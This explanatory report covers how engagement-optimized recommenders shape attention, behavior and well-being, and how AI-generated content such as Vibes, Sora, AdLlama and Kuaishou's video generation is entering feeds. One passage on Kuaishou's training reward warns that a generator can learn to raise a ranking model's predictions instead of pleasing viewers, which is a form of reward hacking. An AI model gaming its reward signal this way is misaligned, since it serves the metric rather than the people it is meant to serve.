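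The app's recommendations changed as the learning explanation predicts. Games, anime and sports, which tended to appear in the same people's feeds as celebrity videos, took a larger share, while books, cars and current affairs lost share. The closer a category was to celebrity content, the more it gained. People also played a larger share of the videos the app offered. An advertisement for celebrities should have raised this share most in categories close to celebrity content, but the increase was spread across nearly all categories and was not clearly greater in those. Luo and colleagues attribute the increase to better choices of videos within each category.

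They also found no change in live-stream viewing, which the short-video ranking does not control. If users had become fonder of the app in general, that viewing should have increased too. The effects also lasted for weeks, whereas those of a single message of under 30 seconds would probably fade faster.

These tests make persuasion less likely to explain the whole pattern, but they are not conclusive. Luo and colleagues did not observe the model's internal estimates and inferred from the feeds that it was learning. People who stay up later may also watch more games and anime simply because those are late-night habits, in which case the feed would be following their behavior. In one supporting test, the share of celebrity videos rose most among people who had previously received a moderate amount, as the theory predicts, but the differences between groups were not statistically significant.

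Among people who saw a reminder because of the campaign, late-night use rose by an estimated 93 percent. That increase is relative to an average that includes the roughly one third of the sample who never opened the app at night. Anyone who saw a reminder at 2 a.m. was already a night user, so the rise relative to their own habits must have been smaller.

Despite these doubts, the experiment is a warning about well-being features. Companies usually judge a reminder by whether people follow it. On this app, the recommender also trained on people's responses to the reminder, while still optimizing for engagement.

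### How to read small averages

The results can be sorted by the four things a recommender may change:

| Change | Exposure | Attention | Behavior | Preferences and beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronological feed, Facebook and Instagram | More political and untrustworthy content | Much less time | Less activity | No significant change |
| Five weeks off Facebook | No feed | About a quarter of the time moved to tracked apps | Less online political activity | Less news knowledge, no significant change in polarization |
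| Algorithm switched on, X | More conservative and activist posts, less news | Engagement up 0.14 standard deviations | More follows of conservative accounts | More conservative on current issues |
| Algorithm switched off, X | More news | No significant change | No significant change in follows | No significant change |
| Hostile posts moved down, X | 91% fewer hostile posts | No significant change | No significant change in reposts or likes | 2.1 degrees warmer |
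| Sleep reminder, Chinese video app | More videos related to celebrities | Time up 2.2% | More late-night use | Not measured |

Effects tend to shrink from left to right, partly because researchers change exposure directly and can affect the other outcomes only through it. A feed is also only one of many sources of information. People who left Facebook still reported getting political information elsewhere about 25 times a week.

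A confidence interval is more informative than the label "no significant effect". When Allcott and colleagues found no effect on issue polarization, their interval excluded effects larger than 0.04 standard deviations, so a large effect over five weeks is very unlikely for the people they studied. Piccardi and colleagues' interval for warmth runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees, which by their conversion equals between a few months and nearly six years of rising hostility. Their experiment is decent evidence that hostile posts affect warmth, but its estimate of the size of the effect is very imprecise.

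The 2020 project also studied political advertising on Facebook and Instagram. According to a research brief from the Cato Institute, the ads returned no more than 30 net votes per $1,000 and had at most a minimal impact on political outcomes, but may have been worthwhile for campaigns because they were cheap. Prior research estimated that television ads return about 6 votes per $1,000.

Averages can hide unequal effects here, as they could in the YouTube experiments. On X, Republicans and independents seemed to account for nearly all of the change. The volunteers may also be unusual. Meta invited 10.6 million Facebook users to the deactivation study, and fewer than 0.2 percent ended up in the main sample. People who couldn't leave Facebook for $150 are not in that sample, and the feed may affect them most.

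The experiments lasted between one week and three months, but many people have used these feeds for a decade or more. The effects may also outlast a trial. In the weeks after the payments ended, people in the deactivation study still spent 23 percent less time on Facebook than the control group.

Users in the two groups can also affect each other because the recommender learns from everyone's data. On the Chinese app, the responses of people who saw the reminders could have changed what the recommender showed the control group. Luo and colleagues argue that this would make their estimates too low. If the control group picked up a fifth of the effect, for example, a measured rise of 2.18 percent would mean a true rise of about 2.7 percent (2.18 ÷ 0.8).

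Narayanan points out that harms to a whole society also reach the control group, so none of these trials can measure what would happen if the whole platform changed. Suppose hostile posts make each user 1 degree colder toward the other party, and also encourage politicians to be nastier, which makes everyone in the country another 3 degrees colder. Researchers who give 1,000 people a gentler feed will find an effect of 1 degree, although giving everyone a gentler feed could have an effect of 4 degrees.

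A trial can also overstate an effect. Someone who quits Facebook while their friends stay misses the news and invitations those friends post there. If they all quit together, they would find other ways to keep in touch, and each would lose less than the trial suggests.

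## Does what people watch show what they want?

Economists often assume that people's choices reveal what they want, an idea known as revealed preference. Recommenders depend on this assumption. The value model adds up predicted clicks, comments and minutes as though each were worth something to the user, and when viewing rises in an A/B test, the company usually takes it as a sign that the feed has improved.

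Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare this to a party host who sees that a guest has finished a bowl of potato chips and refills it. The guest may love chips, or may have hoped the host would take the bowl away. If the bowl had held salad, the host could have safely assumed the guest wanted more. Kleinberg and colleagues show that even a company that wants only to make its users happy can make them worse off if its only evidence of what they want is their behavior.

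### A user with two selves

In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, a user watches a stream of items. An impulsive self reacts first to each one, and with probability p it moves straight on to the next. Otherwise a reflective self decides whether to stay. After each item, the reflective self still wants more with probability q. An item it wants is worth v, and whatever else the user could be doing is worth W per item. They treat the reflective self's judgment as the user's real preference.

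The user first watches the items they want, which number 1 ÷ (1 − q) on average. The impulsive self then carries on for another p ÷ (1 − p) items, which are worth nothing and still cost W each. This gives

items watched = 1 ÷ (1 − q) + p ÷ (1 − p)

value to the user = (v − W) ÷ (1 − q) − pW ÷ (1 − p)

If q is 0.8, v is 3 and W is 1, the user wants five videos, each worth 2 more than the alternative, so the wanted part of the session is worth 10.

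Suppose the app has two kinds of video that are equally valuable but not equally tempting. The impulsive self keeps watching 10 percent of the time after one kind and 90 percent of the time after the other. In the model, a mixed feed is as tempting as the average of its parts. A poor ranking algorithm can't distinguish the two kinds and shows half of each. A better one learns which kind keeps people watching and shows more of it.

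| Share of tempting videos | p | Videos watched | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 6.0 | 9.0 |
| 75% | 0.70 | 7.3 | 7.7 |
| 95% | 0.86 | 11.1 | 3.9 |
| 100% | 0.90 | 14.0 | 1.0 |

Every improvement in prediction would increase viewing in an A/B test. Sessions more than double in length, while their value to the user falls by almost 90 percent. The company can count the videos watched but has no record of the sessions' value to the user.

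If the company then found videos with a p of 0.92, the user would expect to lose 1.5 on each visit and would stop opening the app, so viewing would fall from 14 videos to none. The company would see engagement rise steadily until the user suddenly quit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only temptation varies, the feed that maximizes viewing leaves the user with a value of exactly zero.

Longer sessions can also be good for the user. If the company finds videos that hold the reflective self's interest for longer, so that q rises to 0.9 and p is zero, the user watches 10 videos and gets a value of 20. If q stays at 0.8 and p rises to 0.83, the user also watches 10 videos, but the value is only 5. The company can't distinguish these two cases from session length alone.

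Temptation isn't always bad, since exciting videos may also be better. If each item's value is 3 + p, a visit is worth the most to the user when p is about 0.55, at 11.5 instead of 10. Viewing is highest when p is about 0.94, where the visit is again worth nothing. Engagement can also mislead a company when users aren't impulsive. For example, a ten-part tutorial keeps people watching longer than one short video that would have solved their problem.

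Kleinberg and colleagues' model shows that maximizing engagement can fail to maximize value, but how often this happens depends on what a service offers. They prove that maximizing engagement is nearly as good as maximizing value if no item is very tempting and all items are about equally valuable. Lerman argues that results are likely to be worse on social media because quick, emotional reactions are more frequent and more alike across people than considered judgments. This makes them easier to predict, so a model trained for accuracy will rely on them heavily.

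### What Twitter users said about their tweets

Researchers can ask people whether engagement ranking picks posts they want. For *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) recruited 806 US Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based feed would have shown each person, and the researchers also gathered the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then saw all the tweets in random order and answered questions about each one, including whether they wanted to be shown tweets like it.

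The table gives the differences between the engagement-based feed and the chronological one, in standard deviations:

| Outcome | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Reader wanted to see such tweets | +0.06 | −0.18 |

The political tweets in the engagement-based feed were also more partisan and more hostile to the other side, by 0.24 standard deviations each. Readers felt worse about their political opponents after seeing them.

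Twitter's own A/B tests had found that people spent more time on the service with the engagement-based feed than with the chronological one. So for political tweets, people's behavior conflicted with their stated wishes. Across all tweets the two agreed, but users rated the feed built to predict what they would respond to only slightly higher than the latest posts from accounts they followed.

Milli and colleagues looked at each person's feeds at only one moment and asked about tweets one by one, which is not how people scroll. Their participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. These are reasons for caution about the exact numbers, though GPT-4's labels for the tweets' emotions and politics gave similar results to the participants' own labels.

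In a later audit, *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) surveyed 715 American users of X in the fall of 2024 and had a language model label the posts in their feeds for 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring and protecting nature. They then ranked the values by importance to each person and compared that ranking with the posts.

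Posts from accounts people followed matched their values moderately well, with an average correlation of 0.30. Among those posts, the ones X's algorithm favored ran slightly against people's values (−0.15). The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a replication the correlation for Republicans was slightly positive.

Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies are responsible. Among Democrats, the correlation between people's values and the posts they responded to was 0.41 for reposts, 0.25 for likes and −0.07 for replies. Among Republicans, it was 0.28, 0.22 and 0.06. People may reply to argue, and X weights replies heavily, so each argument could bring more posts like the one that provoked it. The evidence for this explanation is thin, because only about 65 (6.8 percent) of the 961 responses recorded from 149 people were replies. The algorithm may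 also favor some values for everyone, since it boosted posts about tradition and following rules and demoted posts about caring.

If the explanation is right, though, it partly supports using engagement data. Likes and reposts were informative about what people valued, and a company could match what people valued more closely by giving replies less weight, without asking users anything.

### The trouble with asking

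Economists have often trusted people's choices over their statements, because what people say they want may not predict what they do, and because they may say what they think a researcher hopes to hear. Milli and colleagues found another problem with stated preferences when they re-sorted each person's roughly 20 tweets by how much the person had said they wanted to see them. The new top ten were less angry and less partisan than the engagement-based feed, but almost all of the improvement came from dropping tweets by the reader's political opponents and tweets attacking the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common.

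A feed that followed stated wishes might therefore be more pleasant but more of a filter bubble. Milli and colleagues had only 20 tweets per person to choose from, and the engagement algorithm had picked half of them, so there may have been few civil tweets from opponents. When they broke ties in favor of less hostile tweets, the feed became much less hostile without showing people more from their own side.

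Companies already combine behavioral data with survey answers. Milli and colleagues describe a workshop of 18 experts from seven large platforms, who agreed that many platforms train models to predict answers to survey questions such as "How interested are you in this post?" and use those predictions in ranking. They also agreed that this can bring more users back. Companies would have little reason to do it if clicks and minutes were enough. But survey answers are much scarcer than behavioral data and harder to predict, so ranking still relies mostly on engagement.

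Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using scarce survey data to check engagement metrics rather than replace them. A company could ask people after a session how satisfied they were and compare their answers with the session's length. If satisfaction rises with length and then falls, the videos are probably good but also too tempting, and the company should rely less on viewing time. If satisfaction keeps rising, viewing time is a reasonable guide.

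### Time people would rather not have spent

People's behavior can also show a conflict between their two selves if researchers let them make decisions in advance. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2022) reports an experiment with about 2,000 American adults in 2020. Participants installed an Android app that measured their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. One randomly chosen group could use it to set daily limits for each app, which took effect the next day. Setting limits was optional and unpaid, but 89 percent of the group did it. The group's use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16 percent, over 12 weeks. On average, they were willing to pay $4.20 to keep the feature for three more weeks.

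Someone who liked using Instagram for two hours a day would have no reason to pay for a tool that stopped them. The result still depends partly on the setup, because the researchers guided people through choosing limits that matched the use they considered ideal. An option buried in a settings menu would probably have had less effect.

In a second treatment, which tested for habits, the researchers paid people $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39 percent. Six weeks after the payments stopped, they still used the apps 12 minutes a day less than the control group.

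Allcott and colleagues used these results in an economic model to estimate that self-control problems, made worse by habit, accounted for 31 percent of use, or 48 minutes a day on average. This is more than twice what the limits removed, so the estimate depends on the model's assumptions as well as on the measurements. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a policy brief about the same experiment, reports that the effect varied widely, with self-control problems adding less than 10 minutes a day for 22 percent of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13 percent.

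In the second row of the earlier table, 2.3 of the 7.3 videos are unwanted, which is close to the 31 percent figure. The user in that row still gains from the visit, and real users also seem to be better off overall despite their overuse. Allcott and colleagues put the loss from overuse at about $20 billion a year across the United States, while estimates of what Americans gain from a single platform run from $50 billion to over $300 billion a year.

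The experiment did not test recommenders. Some of the 48 minutes may come from notifications, boredom or the browser, and a different ranking system might have changed the figure very little. The experiment also predates much of the growth of short-video feeds, which may be harder to stop watching.

Allcott and colleagues propose a way to separate addictive features from merely engaging ones. Both raise use, but people who plan ahead want to restrict their future time with an addictive feature and allow themselves more with an engaging one. A company could apply this to an A/B test by giving both groups a limit-setting tool and checking whether the group that watches more also sets tighter limits for the following week.

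### Why coming back is not proof either

A company that distrusts clicks can reward its recommender for return visits, as Kuaishou does. In the Kleinberg model, this would stop the company from making its feed so tempting that people quit. But the user keeps opening the app in all four rows of the table, so the company cannot tell from retention whether a visit is worth 9 or 1. Real users may also be slower to quit than the model's users, who correctly judge whether a visit will be worthwhile. Participants in the limits experiment consistently underestimated how much they would use the apps.

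Habits also bring people back, and the payment treatment showed that past use raises later use. Habits aren't necessarily bad, since people also form them around things they value. But a rise in retention can reflect last month's viewing as much as this month's satisfaction.

People may also return because everybody else does. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) ran experiments with real money at stake to measure how much college students value TikTok and Instagram. The usual measure of a service's value to someone is how much they would have to be paid to give it up while everyone else keeps using it. By that measure, both platforms made students better off. When the researchers also counted the harm a platform does to people who aren't on it, the result turned negative. Some active users would have paid for everyone, themselves included,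 to leave.

Suppose a student values a world where nobody uses Instagram at $0 a month, using it along with everyone else at −$20, and being the only one of her friends without it at −$60. She would need to be paid $40 a month to quit alone, so by the usual measure Instagram benefits her by $40 a month. But she would also pay up to $20 a month for the whole campus to quit.

Her choice to stay is neither impulsive nor mistaken. It shows that she prefers using Instagram to being left out, but not whether she is glad that Instagram exists. No A/B test or holdout would uncover her view on that, because her other friends stay on the app throughout. The result may not carry over to adults whose social lives depend less on one platform, and students had to guess what life without the platform would be like. In their brief, Allcott and colleagues add that traps and self-control problems may reinforce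 each other, since one person's overuse makes it harder for friends to stay away.

### Wanting to want something

When a person wants both to keep scrolling and to stop, someone has to decide which desire a recommender should serve. *Recommended Selves* bases its answer on the work of the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. A first-order desire is a desire for something, such as another video. A second-order desire is a desire to have, and to act on, a particular desire. A smoker who wishes he did not want cigarettes has a first-order desire that conflicts with his second-order desire, and on Frankfurt's account he is more truly himself when he acts on the desire he endorses.

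The paper argues that recommenders frustrate second-order desires because they learn from behavior that carries little information about those desires. A lawyer who would rather be a painter but took up law to please her parents still goes to work every day, so a system that recorded only her attendance would recommend more law. The paper also argues that a feed can help people understand themselves, as friends and relatives do, by suggesting things they hadn't considered, if they can see why it recommended something and can change its settings. Without an explanation, users may draw false conclusions about who they are.

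Shirali treats the same conflict mathematically and finds that only users who look far enough ahead can align the algorithm with their interests, which puts much of the burden on them. Part of the difficulty comes from other people's preferences. Someone who wants calm music while working may also love a singer whose songs are distracting. If many other listeners want that singer, the system will start with her songs, and this user has to reject some of them before the system can tell them apart from those listeners. The user may want something else that evening, so even a correct record of past preferences can be wrong about the current session.

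Serving the desires people endorse also has risks. A person with an eating disorder may sincerely want more videos about extreme dieting. Lerman cites evidence that short-video recommenders already show more of this material to users at risk. Neither their behavior nor their stated wishes would be a safe guide to what is good for them.

### Compulsive use and well-being

Researchers do not agree on whether heavy social media use is an addiction. The *DSM-5*, the American Psychiatric Association's manual of mental disorders, includes gambling disorder but not social media addiction. Economists use a narrower definition, habit combined with self-control problems, and by that standard Allcott and colleagues conclude that many people are addicted. In their survey, 41 percent of participants often or always had at least one of the more severe symptoms, such as losing sleep or trying and failing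 to cut down. Most participants nevertheless said their phones made their lives better, while 19 percent said worse.

Cutting back seems to improve well-being a little. Among people whom Allcott and colleagues paid to use social media less, an index of well-being rose by 0.09 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. They say this is 25 to 40 percent of the effect of treatments such as self-help and individual therapy. The gain came mainly from better concentration and fewer distractions. Changes in happiness, life satisfaction, depression and anxiety were not statistically significant. The group with time limits gained 0.04, which could be due to chance. In other experiments, four weeks without Facebook produced a gain of 0.09, and five extra weeks without Facebook or Instagram produced about 0.05.

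These effects are small and fairly consistent, but they come from volunteers who used an app less for a few weeks. The studies measure the effect of using an app less and don't isolate the effect of the feed's ranking. They would also miss harm of the kind Bursztyn and colleagues describe, so the benefit could be larger if everyone cut back together.

The evidence on teenagers is more disputed. Lerman notes that meta-analyses consistently link heavier use of digital platforms to poorer mental health, but unhappiness might lead teenagers to spend more time online. The limits experiment can't settle this, since its participants were adults with an average age of 34. Allcott and colleagues found similar effects among those under 30 and think self-control problems may be worse among adolescents, who may also gain more than adults from entertainment and contact with friends.

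## What changes when feeds are filled with AI-generated content?

The recommenders described so far choose among items that already exist. With generative AI, a service can also predict what a user wants and make an item to match. *A Survey on Generative Recommendation* (2025) reports that the boundary between choosing and making is "progressively blurring". The term "generative recommender" can be misleading, because systems such as Kuaishou's OneRec generate only codes that identify existing videos.

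When a feed's items are AI-generated, a service can use engagement data to shape the items as well as rank them. It can choose among several versions of an item, rewrite the prompts it gives the generator, or train the generator to get better at making whatever people click on.

Selecting among versions of the same content is already common. *Billion-Scale Thumbnail Optimization for Uncurated Short-Form Videos via Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) describes a system on a major short-video platform that tries different thumbnails for a video, updates its estimate of how often people click on each, and shows those with higher estimates more often. The system's designers plan to tailor thumbnails to individual users and use the click data to improve the system's prompts.

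### Why a larger pool adds little

Suppose the appeal of items to one user follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. The most appealing of n independent items then lies roughly √(2 ln n) standard deviations above the average:

| Items in the pool | Appeal of the best item, in standard deviations above average |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.7 |
| 1 million | 5.3 |
| 1 billion | 6.4 |
| 1 trillion | 7.4 |

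Enlarging the pool from a million items to a billion raises the best item by only about 1.2 standard deviations. The formula slightly overstates both values (the best of a million is closer to 4.9 standard deviations above the mean), but the difference between them is about right.

The recommender also has to find the best item. If its predictions have a correlation of 0.5 with the user's real response, the item it ranks first will on average be only half as far above the mean as the best item in the pool. That is 2.6 standard deviations above the mean for a pool of a million items and 3.2 for a billion. With a million items, raising the correlation to 0.61 would improve the feed as much as making the pool a thousand times larger.

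A generator tuned to one person can make its videos more appealing to that person on average, instead of only producing more videos to choose from. If its videos averaged 3 standard deviations above ordinary ones in appeal, with the same spread, the best of 1,000 would reach 6.7 standard deviations and beat the best of a billion ordinary videos. If they averaged 10, a typical one would match the best of about 5 × 10²¹ ordinary videos.

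This illustration is not a forecast. Nobody has shown that a generator can move the average by 3 standard deviations, let alone 10. It would need information about what the person likes, and much of that would come from the same imperfect predictions that rank the feed. A viewer's time is also limited, however appealing the videos are.

The gain from a larger pool depends on how appealing the new items are, how appeal is distributed, and how large the pool was to begin with. If the new items are less appealing on average, the gain can vanish. If a billion AI-made videos averaged 2 standard deviations below human ones, the best would be 4.4 standard deviations above the human average, which is below the best of a million human videos. If extremely appealing items are more common than a bell curve implies, pool size matters much more. Under a power law with an exponent of 3, for example, a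 thousandfold larger pool makes the best item ten times as appealing. Many people's real pools are also small. For someone who wants beekeeping videos in Estonian, going from 100 items to 100,000 would raise the appeal of the best one by 1.8 standard deviations.

### Vibes and Sora

In September 2025 Meta and OpenAI each launched a feed of AI-generated short videos. Meta put its feed, Vibes, in the Meta AI app, where people could scroll through clips, make their own from text prompts and remix other people's. OpenAI released its feed as a separate app called Sora.

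Vibes brought people to the Meta AI app. *Meta AI's app downloads and daily users spiked after launch of 'Vibes'* (Perez, 2025) reported an estimate by the analytics firm Similarweb that the app's daily users rose from about 775,000 to 2.7 million in the four weeks to October 17. On the October earnings call, Zuckerberg said that retention was "looking good" and that use was growing quickly every week, and Li said that people were generating more than ten times as many images and videos in the app as before the launch. Neither gave a retention figure. According to Business Insider's *Internal documents show how many people are using Meta's Vibes AI feed*, Vibes had about 2 million daily users on November 9, up about 1 percent from the week before, compared with about 150 million for Threads.

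Meta had nevertheless begun testing a standalone Vibes app by February 2026, at first in Brazil and Mexico. Social Media Today's *Do you want to scroll through an endless feed of soulless, AI-generated* quotes a Meta statement citing "strong early traction." In August Meta released Pocket, a feed of small AI-generated games that users make from prompts and share. Creative Bloq's *Forget Instagram, Meta's new social media app swaps photos and reels* describes Pocket as part of a wave of experimental apps that still included Vibes.

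Sora started faster, reaching the top of the US App Store, but shut down sooner. Engadget's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app* (2026) cites data from the analytics firm Appfigures showing that new downloads fell 32 percent in December, usually a good month for apps. IBTimes UK reported from the same firm's data that downloads fell from more than 3 million in November to about 1.1 million in February. These figures show that curiosity about the app faded within a few months, but downloads don't measure how many people kept using it. ContentGrip's *OpenAI shuts down Sora app after six months* put the app's revenue from in-app purchases at roughly $2.1 million.

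OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it would close Sora, with the app and website ending on April 26 and developers' access to the model on September 24, according to *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*. Demand was only part of the problem. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) noted that the app used a lot of computing power when AI companies were short of it, and Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* (2026) described it as unprofitable. Sora had also raised alarm in Hollywood and elsewhere about deepfakes, as AP's *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora* (2026) reported. An app with the same users but lower running costs might have survived, so Sora's closure is weak evidence that people don't want AI-generated video.

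### Mixing AI videos into ordinary feeds

Other companies have added AI videos to the feeds people already use. *Defective, Amplified, Contested* (2026), a study of how people understand "AI slop" (low-quality AI content), notes that Google built its video model Veo 3 into YouTube Shorts. TikTok and ByteDance also offer creators many AI tools, including some in the editing app CapCut. TikTok's rewards program pays creators mainly for views, which gives them a reason to make cheap viral videos.

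On these services, engagement can influence what the generator produces without any special training, because creators rewrite their prompts based on which posts do well. For example, somebody might post 50 AI videos a day, see that two of them took off, and ask for more like those two. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025) examined 153 accounts on TikTok and Instagram that produce AI content at scale.

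In October 2025 Zuckerberg described AI-made content as a third body of material for Meta's feeds, after posts from friends and posts from creators. In July 2026 he told investors that the company's new image and video models, Muse Image and Muse Video, would add a "nearly infinite universe of personalized content" and make its services more engaging. If the formula for the best of n items is roughly right, the amount of content matters much less than its personalization. Meta has not explained how it will personalize this content, or whether the system will make videos without a user's request.

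The tools Meta has released so far make content when a user requests it, which is very different from a feed that generates each clip for the person watching. Meta's *Introducing Muse Image and Muse Video*, published earlier that month, says that Muse Image draws on Instagram for social context. In November 2026 Meta added a feature that makes a video of a user's avatar dancing, which the user can share on Instagram, Facebook or WhatsApp, according to Tom's Guide's *Meta's Muse AI can do TikTok dances now*.

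### Generators trained on clicks

The results companies have published for generators trained on engagement come from advertising. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov et al., 2025) describes AdLlama, a language model that suggests new versions of an advertiser's text.

Meta already had records of ads that differed only in their wording, with the same image, title and target audience. The researchers paired these versions and marked the one with the higher click rate as preferred. They trained a reward model on the pairs to score any piece of ad text, and then used RL to train AdLlama to write text that maximizes

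predicted appeal − β × (distance from the original model) − α × (length)

Here β and α are weights. The distance term stops the model from drifting too far from ordinary language, and the length term counteracts its tendency to write overly long ads. Companies use the same method to train chatbots on human ratings, except that here the ratings are clicks from thousands of Facebook users. Purchases matter more to advertisers, but the team used clicks because purchases are rarer and so a noisier signal.

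A ten-week A/B test in early 2024 included 34,849 US advertisers. Those given AdLlama had click rates 6.7 percent higher than those given a model trained to imitate good ads. The p-value was 0.03, which implies a 95 percent confidence interval of about 1 to 13 percent. The AdLlama group also created 18.5 percent more ad variations. Meta's delivery system favors the versions that perform best, so some of the gain may come from having more versions to choose from rather than from better writing. Because the test compared two AI models, it doesn't show whether AdLlama writes better ads than people do.

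Kuaishou has done something similar with video. *Recommendation as Generation* (Cheng, Wang et al., 2026) describes a system that, like OneRec, first predicts the semantic IDs of what a user will want next. One set of IDs describes the content and another describes the style, such as pace and atmosphere. The system has a language model turn these IDs into a script with instructions for each shot, instead of using them to look up an existing video. Three AI agents then plan the visuals, sound and effects, and call other models to produce them.

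Kuaishou trains this system with a reward of the form

reward = user feedback − penalties for falling below minimum quality or relevance

User feedback combines real actions, such as clicks, likes and purchases, with engagement predicted by the company's ranking models, because real actions are too sparse and slow to train on alone. Engagement is therefore the goal, and video quality is a constraint. Relying on predicted engagement is risky because a generator can learn to raise the ranking model's predictions instead of pleasing the viewer, much as the recommender in Carroll and colleagues' simulations exploited a learned model of users.

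In live tests on Kuaishou's ads, the full system raised revenue by 1.87 percent over a recommender that retrieves existing videos. Cheng and colleagues attribute this gain to generation, but generation seems to account for only about half of it. Adding the new codes to the old recommender, without generating any videos, raised revenue by 0.90 percent, and the full system earned about 0.96 percent more than that (1.0187 ÷ 1.0090). In a blind comparison with an older automated pipeline, 20 annotators preferred the full system's videos 52.9 percent of the time and the older pipeline's 34.4 percent. Because both sets of videos were made automatically, we can learn little from this comparison about how the system compares with human video makers.

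Most viewers also don't get a video made just for them, because making one takes about three minutes, while predicting what a user wants takes about a tenth of a second. Kuaishou therefore makes videos for different interests in advance and stores them by their codes. If it has no video for a user's predicted codes, it shows the closest one and queues the missing one to be made. Two people with the same predicted codes can see the same ad.

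| System | What it makes | Known use of engagement data | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdLlama (Meta) | Ad text | Trains the generator | Deployed in ads |
| Recommendation as Generation (Kuaishou) | Ad videos | Trains the generator | Deployed in ads |
| Thumbnail selection | Thumbnails | Picks among versions | Deployed, with feedback to prompts planned |
| Vibes (Meta) | Short videos | Not published | Running |
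| Sora (OpenAI) | Short videos | Not published | Closed |
| "Personalized content" (Meta) | Images and videos | Not published | Announced |
| Live videos for one viewer | Ads or entertainment | Would train the generator | A research goal |

Some research prototypes fall between these. *Personalized Image Generation for Recommendations Beyond Catalogs* (2025), for instance, presents a model that learns a user's taste from ratings and makes new images to match. But neither of the two deployed systems that train on engagement fills an entertainment feed. The commercial case for ads is much stronger, because an ad has a narrow aim and an advertiser who pays for it, while a comedy clip has to earn back its cost through the small amount of extra time someone spends watching. The Kuaishou results therefore may not carry over to entertainment feeds.

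### How much of the feed is AI-made?

The largest measurements come from companies that sell AI detectors. GPTZero's browser extension checks the text of posts as its users scroll, and the company analyzed 43 million posts scanned between February and October 2026. According to Infobae's *Detectan que el 42% de las publicaciones de LinkedIn son creadas con* (2026), it flagged these shares as AI-written:

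| Service | Share flagged as AI-written |
|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 42% |
| Facebook | 25% |
| X | 13% |
| YouTube | About 5% |
| Reddit | About 5% |

The LinkedIn figure covers June to October. The share on LinkedIn rose from 31 percent in February to 43 percent in July and then leveled off. Pangram, a competing detector, had similar results, flagging 41 percent of long LinkedIn posts and 30 percent of short ones between April and June. *AI Content Is Everywhere on Social Media, Especially LinkedIn* (Spero, 2026) reports that Pangram flagged one in four long posts across social media, based on data from extension users who agreed to share it.

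People who install an AI detector may follow different accounts from everyone else, and GPTZero concedes that it can't fully separate changes in posts from changes in who uses its extension. The detector needs at least 35 to 50 words, so it skips the short posts that make up much of X. If it wrongly flagged 1 percent of human posts, about a fifth of the flagged posts on Reddit would be errors, but only about one in 70 on LinkedIn, so the high LinkedIn figure is more trustworthy than the low ones.

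There is less evidence about video, and GPTZero's YouTube number covers only text. According to etailment's *AI Slop* (2026), the video company Kapwing estimated that 21 percent of the videos in YouTube's feed were AI-generated. A flagged post is not necessarily slop, since someone may have used AI to express their own idea. None of these figures measures personalization, and nearly all of this content seems to come from people using AI tools to reach a general audience.

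### Do people engage with it?

Some AI videos find a large audience. In January 2026 YouTube removed more than a dozen popular channels whose AI videos, about characters such as cats or Jesus, had gathered millions of views. These channels don't show how AI videos usually perform, because the ones nobody watches go unnoticed, and there are probably many more of those.

AI writing tools can increase activity on a platform without making the feed better for readers. *The Impact of Generative AI on Social Media* (2025) reports an experiment in which 680 Americans used a social platform with or without such tools. The tools increased participation and the amount of content people produced, and comments got longer. But none of them improved readers' perceptions compared with a version without AI.

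Stated opinions are mostly negative. *User Negotiations of Authenticity, Ownership, and Governance on AI-Generated Video Platforms* (2025) cites a survey in which 70 percent of people felt that AI-generated content would harm their experience of social media. Disclosure can lower trust. In a study of *PaperTok* (2026), a tool that turns research papers into short videos, 36 percent of audience members and 67 percent of researchers said they trusted the videos less after learning that AI had made them. These reactions were self-reported, and the study did not compare people who saw a label with people who didn't. In The Straits Times' *AI writes almost half of LinkedIn posts despite slop crackdown*, one LinkedIn user said he doesn't open posts that his AI detector flags.

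People who complain about AI videos in a survey might still watch them for an hour. Milli and colleagues found a similar gap with political tweets, which people responded to but didn't want. The most useful test would randomly vary the share of AI-made videos in people's feeds for several months and measure both viewing and satisfaction. The studies above used small experiments, surveys and browser extensions, which can't run this test.

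Platforms' behavior is some evidence that AI content can hurt their business. Snap no longer recommends fully AI-generated videos in its short-video feed, and TikTok and Pinterest let users adjust how much AI content they see. YouTube has stopped paying for some repetitive, low-effort videos. Its motive may be its reputation with advertisers as much as viewers' satisfaction, because it wants advertisers to see it as the future of television and a flood of spam would make that harder.

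The effects of such measures can be hard to see in overall figures for AI content. LinkedIn said that since April it had cut views of posts it classifies as AI slop by about 40 percent, but the share of posts that GPTZero identified as AI-generated hardly fell. If slop made up a quarter of the AI posts in people's feeds, a 40 percent cut would lower the AI share only from 43 to about 40 percent.

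### Reasons to doubt a fully generated feed

Cost is the most immediate obstacle. At three minutes per video, making 100 videos for one person's daily viewing would take five hours of processing. Sharing each video among 10,000 viewers would cut this to less than two seconds per person but give up most of the personalization. Costs will probably fall. Cheng and colleagues plan to speed up their agents until they can make videos on the fly, though they have not said when.

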